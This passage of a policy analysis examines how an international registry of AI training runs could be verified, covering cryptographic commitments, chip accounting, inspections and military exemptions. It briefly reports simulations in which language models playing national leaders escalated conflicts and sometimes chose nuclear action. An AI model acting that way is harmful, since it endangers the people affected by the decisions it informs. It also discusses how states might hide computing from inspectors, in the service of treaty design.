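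A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the record is true. If Ardenia had 60,000 chips at site M-2 and sealed the figure 40,000, the code would preserve the false figure. A commitment also does not show that Ardenia listed all its sites. Others can learn very little from a record until it is opened, and a commitment cannot force Ardenia to open one. Philippe and colleagues therefore combine their method with inspections, and expect trust to grow as more of the revealed sites turn out to match their records.

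Hash functions may also become less secure over time. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the result resists this kind of forgery as long as one of them does. Each side could contribute a function that it trusts.

Later work has extended the idea. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), describes how a state could seal a declaration about its missile silos, use a public random number to pick some of them, and show by satellite that those silos were empty. Random selection would also suit a registry, because Ardenia could not steer inspectors towards its most presentable site. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement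 about hidden data without revealing the data. Ardenia might use such a proof to show that its sealed runs added up to the yearly total it had published, but the proof would not reveal a run that Ardenia had never sealed.

### Do the chips add up?

Others can test a declaration by comparing it with the number of chips in the country. The website version of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would make this fairly easy by requiring each state to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, including its location, the type and number of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction.

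Suppose Ardenia opens the part of its record that gives its military chip count, and inspectors compare its declarations with sales and customs records:

| | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On record in the country | 400,000 | 100% |
| At declared civilian sites | 340,000 | 85% |
| Declared as military | 40,000 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | 5% |

A gap of 5% sounds tolerable for a national inventory. But if someone ran the missing chips together at 40% of peak for 180 days, they would produce:

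20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 15,552,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The run would cross the 10^26 threshold on day 145, so the gap is large enough to hide a reportable run. To rule one out over a full year, inspectors would have to reduce the number of unexplained chips to about 7,900, or 2% of Ardenia's total. In a larger country, they would have to account for a greater share of the chips. If the country had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to the five leading American developers together, 7,900 chips would be only about 0.13% of the total.

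Most gaps would have ordinary explanations, such as chips that break, sit in warehouses or change hands, and two offices may count the same shipment. Smuggling is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The range of that estimate is 45 times Ardenia's gap, so a first reconciliation for China would probably settle very little.

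*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, a way to check what the counted chips have been doing. A data centre logs its work, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At 40% of peak, one H100-equivalent does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Ardenia's civilian sites would have 1.47 billion chip-hours available in 180 days, and inspectors would have to verify more than 95% of them to rule out a reportable run.

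The military site is easier to reconcile for part of the year. The declared run took 208 million chip-hours, which is all that 40,000 chips could supply in 217 days, so there was no capacity for a second run during that time. In the other 148 days, the chips could supply another 142 million chip-hours, enough for two more runs of 10^26 FLOP. The ministry would also need to explain to inspectors how it used those days, and it might be reluctant to do so if the chips were running a model for its intelligence analysts.

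### Checking a site that the state has declared

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think inspectors could eventually verify the ministry's account without reading its secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI inside weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. They make four pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to split a large run among distant data centres with little loss of speed, better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing more powerful, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

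Their scheme also relies on commitments, but the hardware makes them automatically. It would work roughly like this at Ardenia's site M-2:

1. Inspectors from both sides examine the computers and then keep watch on them, so that nobody can swap or tamper with the equipment.
2. While the ministry trains its model, security features in the chips, or devices on the network between them, produce a stream of commitments to the code and data.
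3. The ministry later sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and guard.
4. Software there confirms that the material matches the commitments and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. Only the result comes out.

This would fix the main weakness of the sealed record, since the ministry could no longer write down whatever it liked. But the ministry would have to send its secrets to a neutral data centre, which would be a target for foreign intelligence services. Harack and colleagues say that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

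Aarne and Petrie would put more of the checking inside the military site. They propose fitting each AI chip with a small separate processor in a tamper-resistant case, which can confirm what the chip has done. A military data centre could then stay disconnected from all outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied. Both sides would have to trust the processor's design, so they might insist on developing one together, or on using two processors from rival manufacturers, each checking the other.

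Keeping a data centre's location secret remains a problem, because inspectors normally have to visit. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the military moved them to a secret site. Even then, the monitors might reveal the location. If a sensor recorded the exact time of a loud noise, for example, an adversary could compare it with other recordings and work out where the sensor was.

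*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers much the same technology but relies more on people. It proposes six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The study considers only large projects and assumes the state is determined to hide a violation. It concludes that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that a cheating state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on them. The human layers are available sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work. They may work worst at military sites, where staff have sworn to keep secrets and their employer chooses whom inspectors meet.

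One of the easier claims to check would be a ministry's statement that it does no training and only runs a model it has bought. Training needs far more data to pass between chips than answering questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify* therefore suggests wiring the chips in groups of, say, 128, with connections between the groups that carry very little data. The chips could still serve users efficiently but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to see the model or anything soldiers typed into it. The same study finds that most of the more ambitious methods need years of development, and that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them.

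### Finding a site that the state has not declared

The chance of finding a secret site depends mainly on its size. The last column of the table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of that chance, based on what satellites, power lines and intelligence services can reveal. The other figures assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs at 40% of peak performance.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Could others find it? |
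|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 289 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 79 years | Difficult |

A single site small enough to escape notice is therefore too slow for a reportable run. But a state could make many small sites work together, and Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical. If they are right, Ardenia's missing 20,000 chips could be spread across many small sites, and a search for large buildings could miss them.

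*Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres, partly because Scher and colleagues think even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through a channel that left records. Inspectors could ask for random samples of the sales records, which sellers might accept more readily than a request for all of them.

Aarne and Petrie think that a census could find the great majority of chips, since fairly few multinational companies own most of them. They do not think it could prove that a government has no secret data centre, because a government may be able to make companies falsify their records. The government could also divert some of its own chips and report them as missing. That excuse is plausible only where chips often go missing, so a government that cracked down on smuggling would also make its own declarations easier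 to believe.

Whistleblowers might reveal training runs that official records hide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. He would pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would forbid governments to prosecute them. A government running a secret military project in breach of the treaty would be unlikely to respect the ban on prosecution, so the offer of asylum probably matters more.

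If an informant or satellite images pointed to a site, the treaty's agency could demand a challenge inspection. Under the website version of the draft, a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve it, and the state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The state could not remove 20,000 chips unnoticed in a day, but it might be able to delete a model. Inspectors might therefore establish that Ardenia had hidden a data centre but not find out what it had trained there.

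A lower threshold makes it harder to rule out a hidden run. A thousand chips need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^24, the point at which the MIRI draft bans training. To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to find clusters that Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone can find. With a threshold of 10^26, they could miss several such clusters in Ardenia and still rule out a reportable run, as long as the missing chips totalled fewer than about 7,900.

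## Is a registry limited to civilian AI worth having?

A civilian registry would probably be worth having, because companies carry out nearly all of the largest known training runs. But it would do little to reassure governments about one another's armed forces, and its members might find it hard to add military training runs later. Existing proposals differ on whether to exclude military runs, add them in stages, include them from the start or begin with them.

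### Certifying countries on their civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for leaving military AI out. It counts an AI system as civilian unless a state both directs its development and wants it for something sensitive, such as military or intelligence work. Switzerland's Apertus would count as civilian although public universities trained it, and a navy's own model would not. The status of a Genesis Mission model would depend on whether the laboratory trained it for medicine or for weapons.

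Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI partly because companies lead the field. In 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, while American firms invested about $47 billion, and they expect the serious risks to appear first in the private sector. The leading AI states were also already discussing rules for their own companies, which an international body could build on. Arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues do not want civilian rules to wait for it. They still call military regulation urgent and want governments to pursue it at the same time through a separate process.

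Their scheme would work like this:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It might require licences for models above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips.
3. An International AI Organisation checks each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. It certifies the country, not the companies.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell them chips.

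Civil aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Under the AI scheme, companies would give details of a planned model to their own national regulator, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the companies' trade secrets. A registry could collect the main figures from the national regulators.

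A country could pass the audit while its army trained a very large model in secret, because the audit would cover only civilian AI. The trade penalties would not help much either, since an intelligence agency's model never goes on sale. Chips offer a better clue, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could track who owns the chips used for civilian AI and where they are. If 40,000 chips left that list in a year and no civilian buyer reported them, other governments would have good reason to ask where they had gone. But chips that a ministry bought directly might never have been on the list.

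The aviation treaty of 1944 also excludes military aircraft. Airline passengers lose little by this, because a badly maintained fighter jet is mostly a danger to its own crew. A model that escaped its operators' control or helped someone design a pathogen could harm people anywhere, whoever had trained it. Aviation is therefore a good guide to how a civilian registry could be administered, but a much less useful guide to the danger of leaving out military systems.

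### Widening the rules in stages

Belfield would build international oversight gradually, through four institutions:

| Institution | Early stage | Final stage | What would prompt the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | Companies assess risks before a large run | Regulators decide whether a company may release a risky model | More capable and more dangerous models |
| International AI Agency | National institutes test new models | Trial audits and inspections of data centres | Fear that other countries are undercutting the rules |
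| Secure Chips Agreement | A register of advanced chips | No advanced chips for countries outside the agency | Fear of "compute havens", the AI equivalent of tax havens |
| US-led partnership with allies and companies | A pilot project | Agreements with adversaries | Success of the pilot and the runs that follow |

None of the 18 phases in this plan specifically covers military training. The closest are the partnership's final phases, in which it would absorb the remaining private and national projects and might then become the main site for monitoring like that used in arms control.

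The triggers are also vague. "More capable models" could justify widening the rules at almost any time, and a government that disliked the next stage could always say the time had not come. A registry treaty could name more specific triggers, such as a state taking control of a leading developer, or a government computer becoming able to complete a 10^26 FLOP run within 90 days. El Capitan already meets the second trigger.

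Belfield finds the IAEA's history encouraging. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after its founding. But the safeguards spread mainly from some civilian plants to others, and never became compulsory for the armed forces of the nuclear-weapon states. The precedent supports starting small, but it gives little reason to expect that a civilian registry will later cover military runs.

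A slow start would also do more harm in AI than it did in nuclear power, because AI advances faster. GPT-4 came out four years after GPT-2 and took about 10,000 times as much computing to train. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency would have to bring in both China and the armed forces later, and each would probably be harder than anything it had done before.

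### Including armies from the start

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover military as well as civilian AI from its first day. This fits its purpose. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, it matters little whether a company or an army trains it, and one exempt project could defeat the agreement. That project might also be the most secretive one, with a state's budget behind it.

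At present companies spend far more on AI than armies appear to, but a strict limit with a military exemption would soon change that. Scher and colleagues put their ban slightly below the computing used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies would have to stay below the size of a model that already exists. An exempt weapons laboratory with El Capitan could match it in about two days:

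3 × 10^24 ÷ (4.4 × 10^19 × 0.40) ≈ 1.7 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 2 days

A limit on training that applied only to civilian developers would make armies the only lawful developers of the most powerful models, which seems a decisive argument against such a limit. The argument is much weaker against a civilian-only registry, because companies could keep training as before and a missing entry does not make the other entries less useful.

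Including military AI also makes an agreement harder to keep. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. They accept more intrusion when they believe the danger is grave. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war over Cuba at one in three or higher, and Finke attributes states' acceptance of IAEA inspections to fears of this kind. Yet the states with the most nuclear weapons accepted the fewest inspections, so fear alone may not be enough to make states accept them.

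A right to leave could make states more willing to sign. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a company has built a frontier data centre. If a registry treaty had the same rule, a state that began a 90-day run on the day it gave notice would still be a member when the run ended, and would have to declare it. The state could avoid declaring the run by waiting until it had left, but the other members would have had four months' warning.

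### Starting with armies

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggest almost the opposite of a civilian registry. They point out that limits on computing for general-purpose models are contentious because they could hold back innovation and weaken a country's economy. Limits confined to military systems might avoid that problem.

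They also hypothesize that more computing increases specific risks more predictably in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose experiments on how computing affects autonomous weapons, battlefield decisions and strategic planning. If the link proved strong, governments could build a shared system to monitor the computing their armies use.

The first problem is how to define military AI. Fujimoto and Benz count a system as military if an armed force develops, operates or uses it. The Pentagon uses Google's Gemini, so Gemini would be military AI under this definition but civilian AI under the one that Trager and colleagues use. If the limit applied to Gemini, it would restrict a commercial product, and all the earlier objections would apply again. If it applied only to models that armed forces train themselves, it would cover very few large runs.

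Inspectors would also struggle to tell civilian models from military ones, because no instrument can distinguish them. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty, by contrast, used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

Fujimoto and Benz think military AI may be even harder to verify than biological weapons, and they concede that this may not be the time for AI arms control. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without requiring anyone to disarm. A registry of military runs would be such a measure, so their paper arguably makes a stronger case for reporting than for the limits it proposes.

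### Would a civilian-only rule push work into exempt projects?

There is little direct evidence, so the answer depends on how much harder it is to avoid the rules than to follow them. Filing an entry takes a company almost no effort, because it has already worked out the figures. To qualify for the exemption, it would have to give up its civilian customers and accept government security. Belfield says this can involve windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting that covers an employee's finances and sex life. He expects such rules to slow research and drive staff away. A sensible company would not seek the exemption just to avoid filing an entry.

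Stricter rules would make the exemption more valuable. If a regulator took 30 days to approve each run, an exempt project would avoid a delay equal to a third of a 90-day run. If the law banned large civilian runs, a company's engineers could continue their work only in an exempt project.

A government can relabel its own projects much more easily, and other countries would have few ways to respond. They could refuse to sell chips to a foreign compute haven, but they couldn't put the same pressure on an exempt project in the United States, because American companies design most of the best AI chips.

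### How would rivals interpret silence?

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one, but several of them worry about what rivals will believe. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty about other states' abilities could lead to miscalculation. Karl Mueller argues that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough was impossible. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. Belfield blames secrecy for this and similar panics.

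A missing entry would not necessarily cause such a panic. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret training programme. Under a civilian-only rule, no state reports its military training runs, so the government learns nothing from its rival's silence and its estimate stays at 20%.

Now suppose the rule covers armies. A state without a programme declares zero, and a state with one lies and declares zero half the time. If the rival declares zero, the estimate falls to:

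(0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) ≈ 11%

Suppose instead that states can refuse to answer, and that 60% of those with a programme refuse but only 10% of those without one. If the rival refuses, the estimate rises to:

(0.20 × 0.6) ÷ (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.1) = 60%

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Silence alarms rivals when a rule has led them to expect an answer. A civilian-only registry has no such rule for military training runs, so it would not make rivals more suspicious. But it also could not reassure rivals who were already suspicious, perhaps because satellite images had shown a large new building at an army base.

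Armies have a reason to keep some information about their AI facilities secret. Mueller lists concealing the facilities among the ways to deter an attack, because an attacker who doubts that a strike will succeed may not try one. He also lists openness, which can reassure a rival. A ministry could do some of both by declaring how much training it does but not where.

### Do company reports show most of the danger?

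Company reports would show most of the danger of having a very capable model, at least while companies keep their large lead in computing. Chinese companies would need to report too, because the best American models are only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to an estimate Finke uses.

A civilian registry would show much less of the danger that comes from how armies use models. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five older models, including GPT-4, played military or foreign-policy leaders. All five escalated the conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Companies had trained GPT-4 and most of the others for ordinary customers, so a civilian registry could have listed the large training runs behind them. It could not have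 shown that an army had put one of the models in a command centre, and neither could a registry of military training runs.

The companies could also lose their lead, or their training runs could become harder to classify as civilian. Belfield thinks the US government is very unlikely to nationalise AI developers, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to long court cases. He considers a partnership more likely, in which companies train models at sites guarded by government security staff. The companies could still report these training runs. But the government could say that it had ordered the model under its own authority for a sensitive purpose, and the world's largest training run would then fall outside the definition of civilian AI.

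### What Washington and Beijing have said

Recent statements give little sign that either government would soon accept a reporting rule for its army. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes President Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, gives the word as "robust" instead of "globalist". A registry that collected only a few figures would hardly be robust regulation, but it might count as "globalist" because an international body would hold it.

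President Xi sounded more willing to cooperate. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he wanted China and the United States to work together on AI safety and make sure that people stay in charge of AI, but this was not an offer to declare what China's army trains.

The US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The report mentions no declarations or inspections. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The pledge may have been possible because a state can make a promise about how it will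 *use* AI without revealing anything about its chips or models.

Chip controls make a reporting rule harder to agree on. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Declaring its military computing would show Washington how well the restrictions worked, and China might reasonably refuse for that reason alone.

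Wu reported that in September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and planned a separate dialogue on AI for November. They could use either to promise privately to warn each other before very large military runs. That promise would cover the two countries with most of the world's AI computing but leave everyone else uninformed.

### Three designs compared

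The table uses the earlier example of a country with ten reportable runs a year: six commercial, two by companies working only for the defence ministry and two by the armed forces. In the low-detail design, the state reports its commercial runs in full. For military runs, it gives only a yearly count and a broad range for the total computing, with no names, dates or places.

| | Firm reports only | State declarations with an exemption | State declarations, military runs at low detail |
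|---|---|---|---|
| Runs recorded | Six, or eight if secrecy law lets contractors report | Six | Six in full and four as a count |
| Secrets at risk | Companies' plans and methods | Few, because the state filters the reports | The existence and rough size of a military programme |
| Reassurance about armies | Almost none | Almost none | Some, if others believe the figures |
| Likely acceptance by major powers | Moderate, since it could start without a treaty | Highest for a treaty, though the United States objects to international oversight in general | Low at present |

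The first two designs would often produce the same list, because secrecy law would usually stop the contractors from reporting. Firm reporting would be quicker to set up. Trager and colleagues point out that ICANN, the private body that manages the internet's domain names, began without a treaty. A few large AI companies could start a registry in the same way, unless their governments stopped them.

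State declarations would take longer but would be easier to extend. Each country would already have a national authority and a duty to report, so members could add military runs by narrowing the exemption. A registry of company reports would need a new duty on governments. The exemption could still last for decades, since the states that benefited from it would have to agree to narrow it.

Of the three designs, only the low-detail one would give other governments any information about military training, but it is also the one major powers are least likely to accept now. A treaty could include it as an optional line on the yearly form. Governments that wanted to reassure their neighbours could fill it in from the first year, and others could leave it blank without breaking the rules. As more states filled it in, the rest would find it harder to justify leaving it blank.
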